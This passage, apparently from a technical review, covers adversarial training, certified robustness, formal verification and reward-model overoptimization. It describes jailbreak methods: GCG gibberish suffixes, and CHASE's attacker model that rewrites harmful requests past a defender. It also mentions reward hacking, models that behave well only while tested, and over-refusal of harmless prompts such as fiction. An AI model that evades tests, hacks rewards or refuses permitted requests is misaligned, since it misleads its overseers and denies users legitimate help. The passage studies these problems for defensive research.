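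Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part. It minimizes the average of

φ(f(X)Y) + max φ(f(X)f(X′)/λ),

where f(X) is the classifier's score for input X, Y is the true label, and X′ ranges over the altered copies of X. The function φ is large when its argument is negative, so the first term penalizes wrong answers and the second penalizes answers that change under attack. A large λ makes the result close to ordinary training, while a small λ favours stability. If no attacker exists, the second term prevents no errors.

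Even if AI proxy failure stays statistical, human attackers remain, and how much robustness is useful depends on how often they attack. If they alter a share q of inputs, the overall error rate is the natural error plus q times the boundary error. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the robust classifier makes fewer mistakes only if attackers alter more than about 5% of inputs. If each successful attack does 100 times as much damage as an ordinary mistake, the threshold drops to about 0.05%. Robustness against human misuse can therefore be worthwhile for a system that guards something dangerous but not for one that sorts holiday photographs.

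### Whether better training could avoid the loss

Robust image classifiers lose standard accuracy in practice, by 4 to 14 percentage points on average in *VanillaBench*'s same-architecture comparisons (Bunzel, 2026). The theorem explains this loss only if real images resemble the constructed task.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on standard image datasets. They measured the distance between images from different categories in four such datasets, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories, the closest pair of training images from different categories is 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacks in the literature typically change a pixel by at most 0.031. The gaps in the other datasets were also more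 than twice the usual attack size, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" proves that if categories are at least 2r apart, some classifier has perfect standard accuracy and perfect robust accuracy against changes of up to r. This classifier assigns each input to the category with the nearest member. On CIFAR-10, an attack of size 0.031 leaves an image at most 0.031 from its own category and at least 0.181 from any other. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply to such data because it assumes overlapping bell curves and an attacker who can move each weak feature by the full distance between the two class means.

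However, the nearest-member classifier requires a list of every possible member of each category, and developers have only samples. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, show how much this can matter with a task in which all features but one are random signs, and the label depends on those signs through an arbitrary rule. The remaining feature is a tiny number whose sign always matches the label. A classifier that uses only this feature has perfect standard accuracy, but an attacker can erase the feature, so a robust classifier must learn the arbitrary rule case by case. With 27 features and a million training examples, no learning method averages 51% robust accuracy across the possible rules, although a perfectly robust classifier exists for each of them.

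Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, also attribute the tradeoff to limited data. They show that adding correctly labelled examples can make a model less accurate. Suppose that the true rule is y = x₁ and that training chooses the smallest weights that fit the data. A model that has seen no example involving x₁ or x₂ gives them weights of (0, 0). Adding an example with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and y = 1 changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5), which halves the error in the first weight but creates an error in the second. If x₂ has nine times the variance of x₁, the expected squared error becomes 2.5 times as large.

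They fix this with robust self-training. An ordinary model first labels a large pool of unlabelled inputs, and robust training then uses both the original data and the newly labelled data. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that the resulting model is at least as accurate as the ordinary one and that attacks don't increase its error. On CIFAR-10, the method raised standard accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% with 500,000 extra images. An ordinary model trained on the same extra images reached 96.4%, so a developer who didn't expect attacks would get higher accuracy by using the images for ordinary training.

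Two other results limit how far more data can help. Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, covers almost any predictor f. For squared error (with the usual factor of one half), the ordinary expected loss R and the expected loss under attack R_ε satisfy

R(f) + R_ε(f) ≥ L_ε(f) / 6,

where L_ε(f) is the average squared change in the prediction that an attacker can cause. If every accurate predictor changes sharply under small alterations, then no predictor is both accurate and robust. Suppose that the quantity to predict is the sum of 10,000 independent standard normal features, each with a weight of 0.01. An attacker who changes every feature by 0.06 can move the perfect prediction by 6, so its loss under attack is at least 6 by the formula and in fact 18. Always answering zero has a loss of only 0.5, attack or no attack, but it makes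 no use of the inputs at all.

The second result, from *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026), covers two classes that follow overlapping bell curves. When features are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. The most robust classifier first adds a constant to every variance, which reduces the weight of low-variance features with small means. For example, one feature might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If an attacker can move an input by a total distance of up to 0.5, switching to the robust classifier raises robust accuracy from 1% to 71% but lowers standard accuracy from 98.7% to 86.1%. Even unlimited data would not restore the lost standard accuracy. If both features had the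 same variance, the two classifiers would be identical, so robustness would not lower standard accuracy.

The trade-off is therefore inherent to only some combinations of task and attack size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states it as a theorem about certain distributions. The trade-off can vanish for very small attacks. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) recounts a proof that, as the attack size goes to zero, adversarial training merely selects the classifier with the shortest boundary from among the most accurate ones. For clean photographs and small changes, the accuracy loss probably comes mostly from too little data and imperfect training, so more data and compute could reduce it. Requests to a chatbot may be harder, because a teacher and a poisoner can ask the same question in the same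 words. The theorems in this section don't establish how often that happens.

Adversarial training can also improve accuracy when there is no attacker. Tsipras and colleagues found that it raised standard accuracy when they trained on few examples, particularly on handwritten digits, because it made the models less sensitive to irrelevant variation. The benefit disappeared as the training set grew.

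### A certificate from noisy copies

Adversarial training gives no proof that an attack will fail. Randomized smoothing gives one that holds with high probability. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. Prach and Lampert give the standard formula. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, no change shorter than

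(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

The developer doesn't know the probabilities and has to estimate them by running the classifier on many noisy copies of the input. If the classifier gives the same answer for all of 1,000 copies, the developer can be 95% confident that p₁ is at least 0.997, which certifies a distance of about 2.75σ. A million matching answers would certify only about 4.5σ, so a thousandfold increase in computing extends the certified distance by about two-thirds. Prach and Lampert say the method usually takes several thousand predictions per input. Even 1,000 would be a tax of 99,900% on Leike's measure, although running them in parallel would reduce the delay.

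Guarantees also reduce accuracy. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported certifying correct answers for 71% of test images from ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, against changes of length 0.5. The best ordinary classifier that year got 91% of ImageNet images right, according to Bunzel's record. The 20-point gap overstates the loss on ordinary inputs, because the 71% excludes images that the smoothed classifier gets right but can't certify.

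A developer worried only about chance disturbances would need very little of this. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so typical random noise has a length of about 55σ, roughly 20 times the distance that 1,000 unanimous copies certify. The votes already show how the classifier behaves under that noise, and a few hundred offline tests would give a good estimate of the error rate.

Some certificates add no delay during use. A 1-Lipschitz network's output can't change by more than its input does, so if the top answer's score is far enough ahead, small changes to the input provably can't overturn it. Prach and Lampert consider such networks the most practical way to get guarantees, but say that robust networks in general still perform far worse than researchers had hoped, even on fairly simple datasets.

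### Guarantees about what an AI system does

A proof that a classifier's label won't change under small alterations to its input doesn't show whether an AI agent will do damage. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed a broader guarantee in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their scheme needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and a specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

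Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that nobody has models of people, biology or society accurate enough to make it hold in the real world. The objection is strongest for general-purpose assistants, because nobody can write down every acceptable effect of a piece of advice, whereas an engineer can model a power grid or a chip fairly well. The problem remains even if proxy failure stays statistical, since a world model can be wrong without anyone exploiting the error.

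The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI that grew out of these ideas. It had planned to fund a dedicated machine-learning team, but ARIA (2025) said in an interview that successive frontier models had exceeded its expectations, and that it would more likely than not have chosen no team. ARIA now plans to build open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce formally verified work. This could greatly reduce the resources needed for proofs, but nobody seems to have measured yet what the whole scheme of world model, specification and verifier would require.

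Verified software gives some idea of how much work a guarantee takes. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that its 8,700 lines of C code behave as the specification says. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. About nine of those person-years went into tools and methods that others could reuse. The team expected a similar proof to take six person-years the next time, still nearly three times the effort of writing the kernel.

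Writing the top-level specification for the seL4 kernel took only about four person-months, so most of the effort went into the proof, which AI agents might take over. The difficult parts of verifying an AI assistant are the specification and the world model, and people would still have to judge whether those were right. The seL4 proof also relied on assumptions, including that the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

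### Three million tests

When failures happen by chance, testing is an alternative to proof. If a system fails on a share f of inputs, it passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. So after n tests without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests if none fail, or about 4.7 million if one does.

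The cost then depends on whether a program or a person checks the results. If a program checks each test for a cent, 3 million tests cost $30,000. If a person needs one minute for each, they take 50,000 hours, or 25 working years, which is more than the seL4 proof took. An automatic checker that misses half of all failures at random only doubles the number of tests needed, but if it never recognizes a certain kind of failure, its results give no upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

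The calculation assumes that failures don't depend on whether the system is being tested. A system that recognized tests and behaved well only during them could pass all 3 million and still fail in use. The benign premise rules out this deliberate behaviour, which makes testing far more useful than it would be against an adversarial AI. Human attackers can still choose inputs that random tests would almost never include. Developers can also invalidate the calculation by fixing each failure and rerunning the same tests until the system passes. This selects for success on those particular inputs, so they need a fresh set to measure the failure rate.

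The method becomes impractical when the tolerated failure rate is very low. Suppose a system performs 100 million tasks a day and even one catastrophic failure in ten years would be too many. To show with 95% confidence that the expected number of failures over that decade is below one, the developer would need about 1.1 trillion tests, three times as many as the tasks the system will perform in that time. A proof doesn't take more work as the tolerated failure rate falls, which is its main advantage when nobody is attacking.

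Both methods are weaker when conditions change, because test results apply only to inputs like those tested and a proof applies only where its assumptions hold. If one input in 1,000 comes from a situation that the tests didn't cover, the overall failure rate could be as high as one in 1,000 even after 3 million successes. To keep the limit near one in a million, the developer would have to know that such inputs make up less than a millionth of the total, which the tests can't show.

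## Experiments on adversarial training

For image classifiers, adversarial training takes about nine times the compute of ordinary training, and the resulting model makes more mistakes on ordinary images. For language models, it takes little compute compared with the rest of training, and the usual drawback is that the model refuses harmless requests or answers them less well.

### The training loop

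In ordinary training, each update takes a forward pass, which computes the network's answers, and a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight to reduce the errors. Adversarial training adds a search before each update for the input change that raises the error most. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, state the goal as

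min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where x is an image, y its label, θ the network's weights, L the error and S the set of permitted changes. For CIFAR-10 they use the usual limit of 8/255, or 0.031, on the change to each pixel value.

Developers can't compute the inner maximum exactly, so they approximate it in small steps, starting from a random change. Each step computes how the error depends on every pixel, moves each pixel by 2/255 in the direction that raises the error, and pulls back any pixel that has left the permitted range. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps, enough to move a pixel from one end of the range to the other.

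Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, and the weight update needs one more pair. Training with a k-step attack therefore takes about k + 1 times as many passes as ordinary training, or 11 times for ten steps. Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute for ten steps at nine times that of ordinary training. Their figure is probably lower because an attack step doesn't need gradients for the weights. If a forward pass takes two units of work and a backward pass takes four, computing the weight gradients accounts for about half the backward pass, so an attack step takes four units instead of six. They use the TRADES method, which then updates the weights on both the original and the altered image. The total is 10 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 52 units, or 8.7 times the 6 units of ordinary training.

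The multiplier applies only to training. Once trained, a robust network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size, although developers often choose larger networks because these turn out to be more robust.

### Accuracy and compute for images

To find out how far more compute would help, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images. They fitted the error with a formula of the form

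L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but E remains. It depends on the quality of the artificial images, and even with perfect ones the fit predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%.

Their best model reached 74%, three percentage points above the previous record. They trained it on 300 million artificial images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. By their estimate, training the 7-billion-parameter Llama language model took about 40 times as many, though CIFAR-10 is a far simpler task than language modeling. Matching human accuracy under attack would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available at the time.

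Part of the shortfall comes from the test itself. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because the rest no longer looked like their original category. Some of the compute was also avoidable. By choosing better sizes for the network and training set, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the earlier record with 20% less compute for training and 70% less for running the model.

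As of April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, correctly classifies 93.7% of unaltered images and 73.7% of attacked ones. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the leading model dates from 2023 and scores 75.2% on unaltered images and 42.7% on attacked ones. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are close to 100% accurate on unaltered images, so the robust model makes about six more mistakes per 100 of them. If an attack always fools the ordinary classifier, the robust one makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 8% of the images.

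Robustness is also harder to measure than ordinary accuracy, so developers who want it have to spend resources on repeated attempts to break their models. The second-ranked CIFAR-10 model scored 75.3% against the leaderboard's standard attacks, which would have put it first, but a different attack lowered its score to 73.1%.

### What the method buys without an attacker

Adversarial training could still be useful without an attacker if it made networks use more sensible features, and there is some evidence that it does. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which altered images fooled people more easily if the attack was designed against a robust network. Robust networks therefore seem to share more weak points with human vision, and perhaps more of the features they rely on.

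Adversarial training seems to help when developers reuse a network. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that robust ImageNet classifiers were often the better starting point for training on a new set of images, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet. Adversarial examples can also raise accuracy on ordinary images. AdvProp, a method from *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020), normalizes attacked and ordinary images separately so that the attacked images don't distort the network's statistics for ordinary ones. It raised a large network's ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, but it still required attacking the training images.

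Adversarial training protects less well against natural changes, such as new photographs from a different source. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They found that models robust to artificial changes, including attacks, were often little more robust to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped, but only for some natural changes.

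A developer who worries about blur, noise or bad weather can add random distortions to the training images instead of adversarial ones. Random distortions need no search, so about nine such training runs use as much compute as one ten-step adversarial run. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2020) mixes randomly chosen distortions and trains the network to give similar answers to different versions of an image. It more than halved the error rate on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, while adversarial training barely reduced it. AugMix processes three versions of each image, which takes about a third of the compute of a ten-step attack. If the errors arise by chance, random distortion is the better choice for images, except perhaps when a developer plans to reuse the network.

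### Attack and defence in language models

Attacks on text have to search through discrete tokens, which are words or fragments of words, because a word can't be changed by a small amount as a pixel value can. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied such attacks on two families of models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the experiments turned the models into classifiers for six tasks: recognizing spam, judging film reviews, comparing passwords, comparing word lengths, and picking which of two chatbot conversations was more helpful or, in a separate task, more harmless. A seventh task tested whether chat models refused harmful requests.

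Their main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to the end of a text. It uses gradients to shortlist replacements for single tokens, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. The results are gibberish. One attacked email ended with a string that included "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". Ordinary users would almost never write such strings, so training against them protects mainly against people who search for them.

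In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 texts and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from clean data. They strengthened the attack from 8 iterations in early rounds to 64 in late ones, and each iteration tries 128 candidates. In the same units of work as before, the search in one round takes about 70 times as much compute as a single training pass over the 1,000 texts at 8 iterations, and about 560 times as much at 64. These figures assume that no attack stops early and that the program reuses no calculations between candidates, but the search clearly takes most of the compute.

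The total compute is still small, because developers apply the method only after pretraining, the long first stage of learning from general text. On the spam task, adversarial training with 0.001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute cut one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of every size.

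Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness but more compute, in line with Canale's estimate. Size alone did not reliably make models robust. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

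The results are less favourable to the defender when the attacker can also use more compute. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, reported early results in a 2024 talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* He said that doubling adversarial training forces an attacker to use twice as much compute for the same success rate, although defence takes orders of magnitude more compute than attack. In the later paper, doubling the training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed, for every model size. If the attacker's compute grew as the square root of the defender's, for example, the defender would have to quadruple its own compute to double the attacker's. The trend across sizes was better for the defender, and Howe and colleagues think that sufficiently large models might eventually take less compute to defend than to attack, though they are extrapolating from models that are tiny by the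 standards of 2026.

The comparison is between the compute needed to train a model once and the compute needed to break it once. A single training run protects against all attackers, while attackers must spend compute on each new text unless they can reuse an attack. GCG also requires the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial systems.

### Why the classifiers lost so little

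Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved during adversarial training, whereas accuracy on clean images fell. The kind of attack probably explains much of the difference. An image attack can weaken the features that a classifier uses, and Tsipras and colleagues' theorem depends on that. GCG only adds words after the original text, so a model can become robust by learning to ignore them. Howe and colleagues also measured clean accuracy on only 500 texts. For a single classifier that is right 95% of the time, the sampling error is about two percentage points either way, so a one-point loss would be hard to detect.

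Adversarial training may protect against little beyond the kind of attack used in training. Models trained against text added at the end of the input resisted a weaker attack of the same kind, and the larger ones also resisted text inserted nine-tenths of the way through. None reliably resisted text placed at the beginning. An attacker can therefore get round much of the defence by moving the text.

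Howe and colleagues also trained models against random tokens, which are closer to chance errors. That attack draws new random strings until one fools the model or it reaches a limit, which was roughly 1,000 to 2,000 strings in training. This training helped small models even against GCG, whose success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%. Larger models gained less. But someone who accidentally pastes junk into an email draws only one string, so training on random strings without any search would probably be enough protection against accidents.

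Ordinary mistakes were the much larger problem for the two classifiers that compared chatbot answers. These classifiers do the same job as a reward model, and neither reached 75% accuracy on clean text. Adversarial training against strange suffixes does nothing to fix those mistakes. If proxy failure stays statistical, a developer would do better to spend the money on more or better human judgements. Training reward models adversarially on their own errors is a different method that belongs with conservative rewards.

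### Attacks inside the network

Developers can avoid the search over tokens by attacking the numbers that a model computes from them. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) alters the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens. Latent adversarial training (LAT) alters the activations in later layers. Both attacks can follow gradients directly, as with images, and the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests despite the alterations.

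In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) compared these methods on five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They included a form of refusal training that does not search for attacks, but shows the model the beginning of a harmful answer followed by a refusal, so that it learns to stop partway. Their own method repeatedly finds an internal direction that the model uses to refuse, deletes it along with all those found earlier, and trains the model to refuse without them.

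The averages below come from their results for each model. XSTest consists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. MT-Bench rates answers in short conversations on a ten-point scale. The last column gives the average score on six tests of reading and common sense.

| Training | Attack success | XSTest compliance | MT-Bench | General accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4% | 92% | 6.6 | 63.4% |
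| Refusal training, no search | 11.1% | 59% | 4.9 | 55.4% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 46% | 5.6 | 62.7% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61% | 5.9 | 62.1% |
| Coalson and Hong's method | 1.6% | 80% | 6.3 | 62.9% |

LAT reduced compliance on XSTest by about 31 percentage points, but refusal training without any search for attacks reduced it slightly more and did more damage to conversation and general accuracy. Much of the harm to usefulness therefore seems to come from teaching a model to refuse, whether or not it is attacked during training. The comparison is inconclusive because the methods differ in their data and settings. Plain refusal training also gave erratic results. It cut Gemma2-9B's general accuracy by 16 points while barely making the model harder to attack.

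Coalson and Hong ran a cleaner test by changing only the weight that their method gives to harmless examples. With a weight of zero, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model answered 41% of harmless requests. When harmless examples counted twice as much as harmful ones, it answered 94.5%, and attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. A developer could therefore recover most of the lost usefulness with ordinary data and give up little protection.

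The harmless examples also have to be the right kind. Coalson and Hong trained their models on 200 XSTest prompts and tested them on 50 others, so their method was trained on prompts similar to the test set, while the methods they compared it with may not have been. With only 50 test prompts, each one changes the score by two points, and a measured compliance rate of 60% for one model could easily reflect a true rate anywhere from 46% to 72%. On 1,000 everyday requests, compliance averaged at least 94% under every method in the table, compared with 98% for the original models.

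### Learning to recover from bad reasoning

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *AdvChain* that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can go wrong partway. Some harmful answers began with safe reasoning and then drifted, and some refusals of harmless requests began helpfully and grew more doubtful with each step. The researchers call this a snowball effect. It can occur under the benign premise because it doesn't require the model to aim at anything.

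AdvChain trains a model on 1,000 examples, written by another language model, of reasoning that contains a mistake and its correction. In 800 of them, the mistake is starting to go along with a harmful request, and in the other 200 it is starting to refuse a harmless one. The training is ordinary fine-tuning, without an attack at every update, so the k + 1 multiplier doesn't apply.

| Score before → after | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-7B |
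|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.00 → 96.20 | 92.80 → 93.40 |
| AIME 2024 | 71.35 → 69.50 | 51.30 → 49.33 |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.03 → 52.40 | 37.60 → 36.50 |

Zhu and colleagues describe the models' reasoning as preserved. Five of the six scores fell, and the average drop across all six was about one point, so there may be a small real loss, but the individual changes are too small to show it. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, Qwen3-4B's score fell by 1.85 points, or just over half a problem. On MATH-500, the same model solved four fewer problems out of 500.

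Models trained with AdvChain also refused harmless prompts much less often than models given other safety training with the same number of examples. Qwen3-4B refused 10.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts before any of this training, 12.5% after AdvChain, and 26.8% after training on STAR-1, a set of examples whose reasoning contains no mistakes. The two training sets are fairly well matched because AdvChain took its harmful prompts from STAR-1, but AdvChain also included 200 examples in which the reasoning recovers from needless doubt, and these are an obvious reason for its lower refusal rate. When Zhu and colleagues raised the share of those examples, the models refused less and attacks succeeded more often.

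The method clearly helped against people who write jailbreaks. On one set of jailbreak prompts, it cut the attack success rate against Qwen3-4B from 79% to 17%, while STAR-1 cut it only to 37%. A developer would probably accept a one-point loss in reasoning for that, even if AI proxy failure stays statistical.

### Refusing fiction

A much higher price appears in Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, which pits two language models against each other. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to get them past the defender. It receives no examples of known jailbreaks and learns by trial and error from the reward

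R = S × I,

where S measures how far the defender complied and how specific and convincing its answer was, and I measures how well the answer served the original request. A rewrite that gets a full answer to a harmless question instead has a high S but earns almost nothing because I is close to zero. The defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then learns to refuse the successful rewrites.

The average harmfulness score across five kinds of attack that the defender hadn't trained on fell by 43%, from 0.479 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reduction was 29% when the same procedure used known jailbreaks from a single method instead of the attacker's rewrites. The defender's MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, mostly on questions that need reasoning.

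The defender answered only 44% of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. The result varied widely by type.

| Type of harmless prompt | Answered, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 24 |
| Definitions | 19 |
| Figurative language | 6 |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 4 |
| Safe contexts such as games and stories | 2 |

Six out of 25 is 24%, but with so few prompts the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 43%. The overall figure is more reliable, give or take six percentage points. Most of these refusals probably result from the training, since the earlier Llama3-8B answered 98% of Coalson and Hong's XSTest prompts before they trained it further.

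Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the defender can't be as strong without also refusing these harmless prompts. Most jailbreaks that people share involve pretence, especially role-play, so a model that refuses fictional requests blocks the most common type of attack. This argument is somewhat convincing for stories and games, where a harmless request and a jailbreak can look alike. But it doesn't explain why the model refuses figurative prompts, such as a question about how to kill time at an airport, which contains no fiction and which nobody is safer for having refused.

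The defender was also only partly resistant to role-play, as a set of hand-written jailbreaks built on role-play personas still succeeded 27.8% of the time. By contrast, Coalson and Hong's version of Llama3-8B answered 92% of their XSTest prompts, and only 0.5% of attacks on it succeeded. The attacks and base models differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they make it unlikely that robustness requires refusals on the scale of CHASE's.

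CHASE's training data suggests a simpler explanation. Its harmless examples all came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the defender refused none of 100 new Alpaca prompts. It had been trained to answer that kind of request and to refuse fictional framings. Adding harmless stories and figures of speech to the data would test whether the defender can stay robust to attacks without refusing harmless requests of these kinds.

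## Experiments on conservative rewards

Experiments on conservative rewards come close to testing the benign premise directly, because the optimizer is usually a sampling procedure or an ordinary training algorithm with no representation of the evaluator. Some conservative methods raise true quality. Whether those methods are worth using then depends on how they compare with simply optimizing less.

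### Two curves for overoptimization

To avoid paying for human judgements, Gao and colleagues measured true quality with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. For best-of-N sampling, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, and the gain in gold score follows

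R(d) = d(α − βd).

For reinforcement learning, it follows

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constant α describes the early gain and β the later loss. Larger proxy reward models have a smaller β, so true quality peaks later and higher. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples.

Both curves imply that stopping early gives up little of the peak gain. For best-of-N, stopping at half the distance to the peak keeps 75% of it. If the peak is at 1,000 samples, that takes 11 samples, and keeping 90% takes 42. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Stopping halfway to the peak keeps 85% of the gain, and training for twice as long as it takes to reach the peak keeps only 61%.

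In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the widely used KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It made the gold score level off sooner, as stopping training would also have done. The researchers warned that this result could be very sensitive to the training settings.

Developers can also skip the reward model and train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO), but overoptimization still occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods of this kind, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

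### How far the data can support optimization

The early experiments left open how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of human comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simple case in which the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the gain in true quality is at most

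σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and even perfect use of the data can only find the best of those.

The limit rises slowly with more comparisons. With p at 1%, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 2.9 to 4.2 standard deviations. According to the theory, K should grow in step with log(pM), so each doubling of the data allows about 0.7 nats of extra drift, which for best-of-N means doubling N.

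Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and drew up to 8,192 answers for each test prompt. The peak gold score grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but √M and M fitted much worse. The pattern also held when random noise flipped a third of the labels.

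These peaks reflect perfect stopping, because the researchers used the gold score to choose the best N for each proxy. A developer has to estimate the stopping point from human judgements. That need not take many judgements, since 400 comparisons between two versions of a model are enough to estimate the win rate to within about five percentage points.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores using one of the rules that Hahami and colleagues derived. The combined score is the average, the lowest score (the worst-case rule), or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models (the variance-penalized rule).

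In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold reward model and adding noise to the training labels. With best-of-N sampling, the worst-case and variance-penalized rules almost eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70% over a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance.

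Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic that year in *Helping or Herding?*. Their ensembles also beat single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately. But sometimes all the members made the same mistake, and training exploited it.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much such shared errors matter. If J reward models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

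J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models would. In one of their tests, four models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. The typical error falls by 18% instead of the 50% that four independent models would give. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only 1.8.

A penalty for disagreement between scores misses the error they share, and Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect this shared error without further assumptions. The developer needs an outside check, such as human judgement or a program that verifies answers.

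They also compared ways of combining five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For each of 120 test problems, the combined models chose from 32 answers written by a very small language model.

| Selection rule | Correct choices, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 9 |
| Average of five | 12 |
| Lowest of five | 13 |
| Average minus a penalty for disagreement | 13 |

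The two conservative rules each solved one more problem than the plain average, a difference well within chance. The average of five models chose a correct answer about three percentage points more often than a typical single model. A perfect selector would have solved 44 problems. The comparison is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the conservative rules, but every rule failed to select most of the correct answers that were missed.

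A guarantee about the ensemble's errors would require far more data. Afrin and Shihab derived a bound on how much the selected answer's score could overstate its quality, but with 80 pairs of test answers the bound was as wide as the range of possible scores. They estimate that a useful bound would need about 100,000 pairs.

### The cost of more reward models

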